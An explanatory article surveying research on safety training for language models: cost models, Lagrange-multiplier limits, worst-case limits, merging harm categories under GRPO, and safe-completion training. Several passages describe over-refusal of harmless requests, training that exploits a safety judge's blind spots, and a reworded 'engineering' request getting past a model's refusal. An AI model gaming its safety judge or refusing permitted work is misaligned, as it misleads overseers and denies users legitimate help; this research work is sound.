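The labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, a cut-off that comparisons alone don't provide. If y₁ is harmful with a cost of 2 and y₂ is harmless with a cost of −1, the three terms add up to about 0.49. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to about 9, because the harmless response now has a cost of 9.

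Dai and colleagues made the cost model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. It ranked about three-quarters of test pairs in the same order as the raters, and in the last two rounds of training it put about 85% of responses on the correct side of zero.

### A limit on the average cost

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as the highest average reward for which every response has a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

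maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0.

J_R is the chat model's average reward over prompts and responses. J_C is its average cost plus a constant, d, that sets how strict the limit is. d was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower in those two rounds.

To enforce the limit, the method gives cost a variable weight, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training in effect raises

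(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a detailed answer to a harmful request has reward 4 and cost 2, while a refusal has reward 1 and cost −3. With λ at 1, the answer scores 1 and the refusal 2, so training favours refusal. With λ at 0.2, the answer scores 3 and the refusal about 1.3. The preference switches at λ = 0.6. The multiplier is therefore a weight on harm relative to helpfulness, and the algorithm sets it during training with the rule

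ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C,

where α controls the speed of adjustment. In the first round α was 0.01 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were 5 above the limit, one update would raise λ by about 5%. If it were 5 below, λ would fall by about 5%, and training would put more emphasis on helpfulness.

The method greatly improved a weak starting model. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. By human labels, harmful responses on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

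"Safe RLHF" compared its multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier did. In another test, harmlessness improved much less when the output of a safe/unsafe classifier replaced the cost model. The comparisons used to train the cost model evidently contained useful information about degrees of harm that yes/no labels left out.

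### What the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment tested

PKU-SafeRLHF's cost model also outputs one number, and the dataset's category and severity labels can affect it only through the raters' comparisons. According to the annotation instructions, raters can in theory use severity grades to choose the safer response, but they must also choose between responses with the same grade.

A single score seems to carry some information about how bad a response is. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses, less safe responses tended to have higher costs, and a cost of zero fell close to the boundary people drew between safe and unsafe.

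Ji and colleagues also compared joint and separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They trained three Alpaca models, based on successive generations of Meta's Llama, and compared each with its original version. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Model | Harmlessness, judged together | Harmlessness, judged separately | Helpfulness, judged together | Helpfulness, judged separately |
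|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca2 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Separate judgements gave better results in every row, although the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca1 is negligible. Part of the improvement may come from the algorithm, because the models with separate judgements also used the cost limit and multiplier, while the others used ordinary RLHF.

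This experiment tests whether to score harm separately from helpfulness. It provides no evidence on whether to score each kind of harm separately, because both versions combine all 19 categories into one number. Testing that would require a third version, trained on the same responses with a separate score for each category.

In the same experiment, models trained by the same method on BeaverTails, which has 14 categories, won only 83.7%, 63.8% and 77.1% of the harmlessness comparisons. PKU-SafeRLHF's longer list of categories isn't necessarily the reason for its better results, because the datasets also have different prompts and responses, and GPT-4 helped to label only PKU-SafeRLHF.

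### What an average hides

Two models can have the same average cost and very different risks. Suppose that one response in 1,000 from model X has a cost of 100, one response in 10 from model Y has a cost of 1, and all their other responses have a cost of 0:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Responses with a cost above 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
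| Average cost of the worst 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Highest cost | 100 | 1 |

A limit on the average treats these models as equally safe. Even the average of the worst 10% doesn't distinguish them, because it averages X's one terrible response with 99 harmless ones.

Real cost models also give negative scores to safe responses, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7 and the model meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training. Dai and colleagues reported only 2.45%, but they used human labels and measured after three rounds of training.

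Averaging costs also assumes that equal differences in cost mean equal differences in harm. The cost model learns from comparisons, so the difference in cost between two responses mainly reflects how reliably raters would call one more harmful than the other. Nearly all raters would call an insult more harmful than a greeting, and bomb instructions more harmful than an insult. The two differences in cost could therefore be similar, even though going from an insult to bomb instructions is a much larger increase in harm.

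### Limits on violations

One way to stop safe responses from offsetting harmful ones is to count every negative cost as zero before averaging. In the example above, the average then becomes 2 instead of −0.7, and the model breaks the limit. The average can be zero only if no response has a positive cost, so this change restores the goal that Dai and colleagues had set aside. The 2024 paper reports that, with this change, only a few responses per batch were unsafe late in training.

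*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) averages the costs first and applies a fixed penalty only if the average exceeds the limit. This removes the multiplier, which Pandit and colleagues consider unstable. Because the averaging comes first, safe responses can still offset harmful ones, and they acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average and not for each response. Human raters preferred its responses to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness in 59.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, so the penalty may not explain this result.

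A different weakness is that a developer knows a model's average cost only from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to deal with this. They set some prompts aside, train the model under a stricter limit than they need, and then measure its costs on the unused prompts. They calculate an upper bound on the true average:

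sample average + t × (standard deviation / √number of prompts).

The value of t depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts, and is about 1.28 for a 10% risk and a large sample. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the limit is zero, the sample average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. With 100 prompts and the same average, the bound is about 0.8 and the model fails.

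In 30 trials with an accepted risk of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just enough trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 10%. In a separate comparison with one trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest (−9 and −12), and the new method broke none.

This guarantee limits the chance of releasing a model whose average harm score is too high, but not the chance that a user receives a harmful response. Model X would pass as easily as model Y if their averages were measured precisely. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the developer tested, which people trying to get around the safety training won't do.

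### Limits on the worst responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, put a limit on the whole distribution of costs. They sort a model's responses from the lowest cost to the highest and compare them, position by position, with those of the model before training. If Q(q) is the cost at position q, where q = 0.99 means that 99% of responses cost no more, the requirement is

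∫ w(q) × max(Q_before(q) − Q_after(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The left side adds up the reductions in cost at all positions from 0 to 1. The weight w(q) sets how much each position counts, and κ is the total reduction that training must achieve. Equal weights count mild and severe responses alike. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a worst fraction of responses, as in the rows for the worst 10% and 1% above.

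They trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different weights. The cost model judged which responses were safe, and GPT-4o-mini compared the versions with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Version | Safe responses | HarmBench wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| All weight near one position | 88% | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |
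| Weight on a worst fraction (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| Weights that rise exponentially | 96% | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |

Using the whole distribution of harm scores with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement came from giving more weight to the worst responses. The CVaR version gave more safe responses than Safe RLHF, and its worst responses had lower harm scores, but its average harm score was higher, so a limit on the average would have favoured Safe RLHF.

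The evidence is still modest. Each version had only three training runs, and HarmBench results often differed by several percentage points between them. The CVaR version also scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF with the reward model. The formula counts only reductions in cost, so with equal weights, a model could meet the requirement by improving its mildly harmful responses even if its most harmful ones got worse.

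Other researchers give bad outcomes more weight when training on the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses. *TAP* (2026), a method for AI agents that carry out tasks, gives attempts at the same task exponentially more weight as their reward falls, because in an ordinary average "a rare catastrophe is averaged away". If seven attempts earn the same reward and an eighth goes badly wrong, the formula gives the bad attempt about 98% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in an ordinary average. But a failure can only be given weight if it occurs in training, and one that happens once in 1,000 attempts would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

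*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the chat model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. Like the methods that limit cost during training, it uses a single cost model.

### When the score is wrong

All these limits depend on the score being right. If a harmful response mistakenly gets a score of −3, it won't be counted among the worst 1%, however harmful it is.

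Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model classed many safe responses as unsafe. In one example, the prompt asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the response said that this is not realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model classed this response as unsafe, apparently because of the topic. It classed only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier, trained on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe, classed 786 of them as safe, and a human expert agreed on 714 of those.

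They partly blame the comparisons. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe/unsafe labels, so pressure to give a safe response a higher cost than an even safer one could push its cost above zero. This argument is weaker against the formula Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. Dai and colleagues also found in their test that a classifier gave a worse training signal than comparisons. The two groups used different data, so the dispute remains open, but the results on the 714 safe responses show that a cost model can do well on its own test data and badly elsewhere.

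Errors that let harm through are more dangerous, because training can reward them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Jev, a commercial AI judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Developers can send uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but if Jev is at least 93% confident that a response is safe, the response gets no further check. Harmful responses that go unchecked this way are the judge's blind spot. Before any training, the blind spot contained 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful.

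Lee and colleagues measured both the amount of harm in the judge's blind spot and its share of all remaining harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge confidently passes 10 of them. After training, 8 are harmful and the judge confidently passes 5 of those. The blind spot's share of the remaining harm has risen from 10% to 63%, but the number of harmful responses in it has halved.

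Something similar happened when Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with one minus the judge's probability of harm as the reward. With Qwen3Guard as an independent check, the amount of harm that the judge missed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, but it usually rose as a share of the remaining harm. In the main run, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Training removed the harm that the judge could detect faster than the harm it missed, but it didn't teach the model to produce more of the harm the judge missed.

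The result was worse when Lee and colleagues turned the same judge's probabilities into a yes/no reward, with harm in the blind spot rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. The algorithm learns by comparing eight responses to the same prompt, so it needs their rewards to differ, and yes/no rewards often don't. With the yes/no reward, all eight rewards were the same in 92% of groups of responses to harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. This supports using a finer signal than a yes/no label, but a probability reflects how sure the judge is, not how severe the harm is. Lee and colleagues didn't test rewards with three or five grades.

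With the yes/no reward, harm increased by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, but by a statistically insignificant 1.1 and 1.2 points on all others. The trained models still did better than the original on HarmBench, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem. With a second checking model, gpt-oss-120b, the change on the health prompts was not significant, so the increase there needs confirmation.

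Adding a second judge catches only some of the harmful responses that the first one misses. Of 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed 15 and 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. In a later human check of 200 responses, people judged ten of Jev's confident passes harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two human annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.21) and at first never both called the same confident pass harmful, so many of the misses that the judges share may be borderline cases.

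### The case for a single score

Despite these weaknesses, a single score can make a model much safer. Lee and colleagues' best reward, which added a helpfulness term, cut successful attacks on Llama from 28.7% of HarmBench requests to 3.3% or less. Dai and colleagues also achieved a large reduction with one cost model, one limit and one multiplier.

A single cost model can learn from all the data. If PKU-SafeRLHF's 166,800 comparisons were divided evenly among its 19 categories, with each comparison in only one, a separate model for each category would have fewer than 9,000. In practice, rare categories would have far fewer. A shared model can also apply what it learns from one kind of harm to another, for example that exact instructions are usually worse than vague remarks. A single score also avoids double counting when a response falls into overlapping categories.

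Training against a single score is probably more stable too. Pandit and colleagues report instability with one multiplier, and 19 multipliers would have to adjust at the same time, some of them on very little evidence. If a category makes up 1% of prompts, more than a third of random batches of 100 will contain no example of it.

Safe RLHF could use several harm scores, because its mathematical framework, a constrained Markov decision process, allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. Dai and colleagues used one cost and planned to add more categories of preference later.

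## How can separate harm categories be combined in training, and at what cost?

The framework behind Safe RLHF allows many harm scores, but the step that updates the chat model still needs a single number for each response, called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Developers who keep harm categories separate therefore have to merge them. They can do this when they calculate the reward, after they rescale each score, or through limits that apply to each category across many responses, and what they lose depends on where they merge them.

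### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, written without chatbots in mind, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from an agent maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, in its environment. They expected the objection that animals and machines have several goals at once, and replied that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They saw learning with several objectives as a specialised problem, and argued that solutions to such problems rarely generalise, whereas a method that maximises one reward well would handle the special cases too.

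In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry, so a method for lists is more general. They also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable, because an agent that has learned how its actions affect each goal can change its behaviour almost at once when the goals change, while one that has seen only a total can't. They point to animals, which must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, and that evolution optimises only reproductive success.

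The point about adaptability applies only partly to harm training, because a developer who changes a weight still has to retrain a chat model that learned from the old total. The strongest objection from Vamplew and colleagues is the mathematical one that some trade-offs cannot be reached by any weighted sum.

### A response that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, and raters grade each response from 0 to 4 for physical injury and for privacy violation. Response P has grades (0, 4), Q has (4, 0) and R has (3, 3). With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the weighted sum of the grades is 4w₂ for P, 4w₁ for Q and always 3 for R. One of the weights must be 0.5 or less, so either P or Q has a sum of at most 2, and no choice of weights gives R the lowest sum.

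The rule "nothing at grade 4" rejects P and Q and selects R. A developer might well want this rule if grade 4 means that people could die. On a graph with one category on each axis, R is on the far side of the straight line from P to Q, as seen from zero. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards from zero and choosing the first response it touches, which is always P or Q.

A limit on averages doesn't help. A model that gives P half the time and Q half the time has average grades of (2, 2), so it meets a limit of 2.5 in each category even though every response contains a grade 4 harm. A model that always gives R breaks the same limit.

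Whether this is an argument against a single reward depends on what the grades mean. If harm is proportional to the grade, alternating between P and Q does less harm than R, and the weighted sum is right. If grade 4 is far worse than that, the developer can recode the grades before adding them. If grade 4 gets a penalty of 10, P and Q total 10 each and R totals 6, so R scores better, and the reward is still one number. Silver and colleagues had already allowed for this by saying that a scalar can also represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Vamplew and colleagues mainly answer the claim about weighted combinations, so their example is a stronger argument against adding raw grades, as many developers do, than against using a single reward.

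### Four combining rules

The table applies four kinds of rule to the three responses:

| Rule | How it merges the categories | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiplies each grade by a weight and adds | P, Q or a tie between them |
| Worst category | Takes the highest grade | R |
| Strict priority | Compares the most important category first and uses the others only to break ties | P if injury comes first, Q if privacy does |
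| Limit and multiplier for each category | Raises a category's weight while its average is over the limit | With limits of 2.5, a mixture of P and Q |

Unlike the worst grade, a weighted sum rewards improvement in any category, but a large improvement in one can offset a decline in another.

The worst-category rule prevents such trades. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a version of it to prevent over-refusal. When the prompt is harmless, the reward depends on the lowest of three scores, for safety, usefulness and honesty. A needless refusal that scored 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9 would average 0.67, but its lowest score would be 0.1, so it couldn't earn a good reward merely by being safe. This version combines safety with other qualities rather than combining several kinds of harm.

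Strict priority suits a developer who would never accept more weapons risk in exchange for less rudeness. Vamplew and colleagues' point that a single number can't represent such an ordering holds for quantities that vary continuously, but a single number is enough when each category has only a few grades. For example, adding the privacy grade to five times the injury grade puts any difference in injury ahead of every difference in privacy. The toxicity index for cancer drugs is similar but gives priority to higher grades instead of particular categories. With 19 categories, though, the first would need a weight about 3.8 trillion times that of the last, and the lower categories would have no practical effect on training.

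Averaging also weakens the priority. Suppose a version of a model lowers the injury grade by 1 in a tenth of its responses but raises the privacy grade by 1 in all of them. The average total rises by 0.5, so training rejects this version even though it causes less injury.

It is easy to write a reward formula that fails to put the most important requirements first. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals with a checklist of five primary and four secondary requirements. If a proposal meets at least four primary requirements, its reward is the number of primary requirements it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets from the whole list. This is meant to prioritize the primary requirements, but under the published formula a proposal that meets all nine requirements earns 5, while one that meets only three primary and all four secondary requirements earns 7.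 After training, the share of first drafts that met the writing requirement rose from 75% to 96%, but the share that dealt properly with risks rose only from 1% to 3%. The formula may not be the reason for the small gain on risks, but it gave the model little incentive to do better.

### Rules, statements and principles

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not threatening the user, not using stereotypes and not pretending to be human. Raters tried to make Sparrow break one particular rule and then judged whether it had, which let them concentrate on one rule at a time. The researchers used these judgements to train a model that takes a rule and a conversation and estimates the probability of a violation. During reinforcement learning, they combined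 the rules by adding the model's estimates to a score for how much people would like the response. Sparrow still broke a rule in 8% of raters' attempts to make it do so.

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an AI judge estimates whether each of a list of statements is true of a response, for example that it apologises, is judgemental or contains forbidden content. Training adds a weighted sum of these estimates to a helpfulness score. The researchers fitted the weights to responses they had already ranked from ideal to unacceptable, instead of choosing each weight by hand. The ideal response depends on the category of the request. A request for help with a crime calls for a short refusal, and a message about self-harm calls for a sympathetic one. Most of the statements describe the form of the response, not how severe its harm would be.

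Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested whether it matters how separate scores are combined. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each of 12 principles, including toxicity, bias, factuality and conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle, then used their combined scores to train small chat models. People much more often chose the Llama-2-7B model trained on the combined scores over one trained with a single preference model.

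Williams compared seven rules for combining scores and found the differences between their results "indistinguishable from noise". The rules included a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median, the geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement between the scores. All seven beat a single preference model. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, a small and old model, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

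The result is surprising because these rules can give opposite rankings. If a category's score is 4 minus its grade, P becomes (4, 0), Q becomes (0, 4) and R becomes (1, 1). The average is 2 for P and Q and 1 for R, so it ranks R last. The lowest score and the geometric mean are 0 for P and Q and 1 for R, so they rank R first. Such conflicts were probably rare in the experiment. When one response is better than another on every principle, all the usual rules rank it higher. The judge also compared overall quality on ordinary test prompts, and a change in rare, severe harms would hardly affect that comparison. Williams's result suggests that developers gain from separate judgements even if they merge them crudely, but it doesn't show that merging is harmless when categories conflict.

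How often training goals conflict depends partly on the prompts. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt in a safety set. More than 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and taking 64 samples instead of 16 didn't help. No combining rule can select a safe and helpful response if the model never writes one, so they rewrote the prompts to contain both a harmless and a risky request. They report an average improvement of 4.6% when training for both goals together. They treat harm as one score, but the same reasoning applies to separate harm categories. If the model could also write a response graded (1, 1), then summing the grades, using the worst grade and limiting the averages would all select it over P, Q and R.

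### Rescaling each score before adding

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates each advantage from the rewards in that group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If developers add several rewards together first, this division can erase differences between the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, illustrate this with two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. In one case the responses have totals of 0 and 1, because the better one meets one requirement. In the other the totals are 0 and 2, because it meets both. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. GDPO instead rescales each reward separately within the group and then adds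 the results:

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

A response that meets both requirements now gets twice the advantage of one that meets only one. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. This preserves these differences but keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

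Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on calls to software tools, mathematics and programming, with two or three rewards each. The table gives some of their results:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
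| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) later found in *BalCapRL* that the method also helps with continuous rewards in an image-captioning model. None of these experiments concerned harm categories.

For harm, GDPO would fix less than the example suggests. Within any one group it is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much each score varies. In a group of P, Q and R, GDPO gives P and Q advantages of +0.32 and R an advantage of −0.64, so training still moves the model away from the only response without a grade 4 harm. GDPO also doesn't always separate responses with equal totals. Liu and colleagues mention three responses with a total of 1 each, two of which meet the first requirement while the third meets the second. By their formula the two rewards cancel exactly,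 so all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues expect them to be non-zero.

A more serious problem is that rescaling discards severity grades. Suppose one of two responses is 2 points more helpful but contains some fraud, while the other contains none. GRPO makes the more helpful response more likely if the fraud is grade 1, because its total score is higher, and less likely if the fraud is grade 4, because its total is lower. GDPO rescales helpfulness and harm separately, so the two differences cancel and the advantage is 0 in both cases.

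One possible remedy is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a grade 4 harm keeps four times the effect of a grade 1 harm. However, when Liu and colleagues trained a model this way in the tool-calling experiment, it never learned the required format, scoring 0%. Developers would have to check whether the same happens with harm scores.

Liu and colleagues also found that adjusting weights doesn't always work. Their mathematics models quickly learned to keep answers short, which was easier than getting them right. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving credit for a short answer only if it was correct raised one model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%. A safety developer might have a similar problem if avoiding slurs is easier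 to learn than withholding subtly dangerous instructions. Giving the dangerous instructions category a somewhat larger weight might then change little.

### A limit for each category

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can choose how much of each harm to tolerate. *L3Ms* (2024) took this approach with a minimum for each of several preference scores. For harm categories, training would in effect maximise

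reward − λ₁ × (C₁ − d₁) − λ₂ × (C₂ − d₂) − …

where C₁ is the average harm in the first category, d₁ is its limit and λ₁ is its multiplier, which adjusts during training as the single multiplier in Safe RLHF does. A limit such as "fraud in at most 1% of responses" is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.37.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO interferes with these multipliers. If the algorithm adds up the reward and the penalties before it rescales them, the effective weight of category k is

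λ_k × (spread of category k) / (spread of the total).

A yes/no harm that occurs in one of eight responses has a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.33, and one that occurs in half of them has a spread of 0.5. With equal multipliers, the rarer harm gets two-thirds of the weight of the more common one. Raising one multiplier also changes the spread of the total, which alters the effective weight of every other category. Girgis and colleagues rescale each score before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does, and report that their models kept to the limits better. They tested this in a simple grid world with lava and a draining battery, in simulated driving and in mathematics, but not on harm categories.

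Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that answers questions about images under two limits of 10%, one on harmful help and one on over-refusal, and found two ways such limits can fail. One follows from GRPO's formula. If p is the probability that a response is harmful and λ is the penalty multiplier, the reward after the penalty is 1 − (1 + λ) × p. Within a group of responses to a harmful prompt, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor (1 + λ). The multiplier rose above 3 with no useful effect, and the rate of harmful responses to test prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without any limits.

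The other failure came from the scorer, a small AI model that ranked responses well but overstated the rate of refusal. Its estimates averaged 18% on harmless prompts, where the true rate was 2%. Since 18% is above the limit, the multiplier kept rising in response to refusals that weren't happening, which made the limit on harm harder to meet. In general, if a scorer overstates a rate by b, a limit of d on the estimated rate is a limit of d − b on the true rate.

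Han corrected the scorer with labelled examples and rescaled each score before applying the multipliers. Harmful responses fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% with rescaling alone. But refusals on 100 harmless test requests rose to 4.0%, from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO.

*Safety as a Budget* still has only one limit for all kinds of harm. *Cat-DPO*, by Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), separates them most directly. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In methods of this kind, a safety margin sets how strongly the model must favour the safer response. Cat-DPO gives each harm category its own margin and adapts it during training. *Cat-DPO* argues that a single safety score, applied in the same way to every pair, produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively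 unsafe in a minority of categories. Because there is no reward to calculate, a response's grades don't have to be combined into one number, although the training still adds up the losses from all the pairs.

Stopping a model from alternating between P and Q requires a limit on each response, because a separate limit for each category would still allow the alternation. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. The model must be likely enough to refuse each harmful prompt and unlikely enough to refuse each harmless one. The algorithm can relax the limit for the most difficult examples, for a penalty, so that a few outliers don't ruin the rest of the training. One model trained with strict limits refused all the harmful test prompts, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the methods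 with average limits at the same refusal rate. The limits apply to the training examples, so they don't guarantee good behaviour on new prompts.

Some developers apply categories only after training. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) calculates a risk score for each category from the model's internal state and uses the scores to steer the model as it writes. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets separate limits on two harm scores when it filters responses. One of these scores averages the probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, so a response that is 90% likely to involve weapons and has no sign of the other two would score only 0.3. Averaging can therefore hide a severe harm even in a system with several limits.

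### The costs of more categories

Rare categories provide little to learn from, especially since GRPO can use only prompts on which the responses get different scores. Han began with 598 harmful prompts and kept the 130 on which some of the model's four responses were harmful and some were not. Split among 19 categories, those prompts would average about seven per category. Memory is a smaller obstacle. Williams stored the preference models as small add-ons to one shared model and used no more memory during reinforcement learning than with a single preference model.

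Each category with a limit also needs an accurate scorer. Han needed about 200 labels for each question to reduce the error in the average to about one percentage point. Labeling 19 categories at that rate would take 3,800 labels, which is affordable, but a random sample of 200 responses contains only about two examples of a harm that occurs in 1% of them. Severe harms also have the lowest limits, so small errors matter more. If the limit for weapons instructions is 0.5% and the scorer overstates the rate by one point, the model can never meet the limit. The multiplier then rises to the maximum set by the developer, which determines how cautious the model becomes in place of the limit.

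False alarms also add up across scorers. Suppose each of 19 scorers wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent. A rule that rejects any flagged response would then reject about 17% of harmless responses. Making each scorer less sensitive would reduce these false alarms but let more harmful responses through.

Training can also exploit the scorers' mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that generate several responses, discard those that a safety model rejects and return the one with the highest reward. Some harmful responses pass the safety model by mistake, and the reward model may give them high scores. If 1% of the responses that pass are harmful and the reward model always scores those highest, a system choosing among 64 passing responses will return a harmful one about 47% of the time. With separate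 categories, a response whose only harm is fraud has to pass only the fraud scorer, so the weakest scorer largely determines how much harm remains. An additional score for overall harm would provide a second check.

Someone still has to decide how much each category matters. Williams fitted the weights to a set of human preferences instead of choosing them, but the weight for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, had the wrong sign. The people making the comparisons had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response, so the fitted formula rewarded it. Because each principle had its own score, Williams could see the problem, and a developer could correct that weight without collecting new judgements. A single preference model would have learned the same bias, but the bias would not have been visible. Setting a limit of 1% for fraud and 0.1% for self-harm also requires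 a judgement about their relative importance, and PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories would need 19 such limits.

Pandit and colleagues reported instability with one multiplier. It could get worse with several, because correcting one category can push another over its limit, for example if the model replaces instructions with insults. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the design of updates that provably settle at the last step as an open question, and proposes a method with that guarantee. The last step matters because developers release the model that training ends with, not an average of the versions along the way.

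## Does penalising harm by severity change how models fail?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe-completion training. Its written policies keep harm categories, but the reward reduces each response's safety to one graded number. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's earlier refusal training and found that safe-completion models were more helpful, at least as safe in most tests, and less harmful when they failed. However, OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once, so the grading may not be the cause of these differences.

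### From refusing requests to judging answers

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests, so its behaviour can depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two requests for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5 withheld the figures even in response to the engineering version, but it pointed to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

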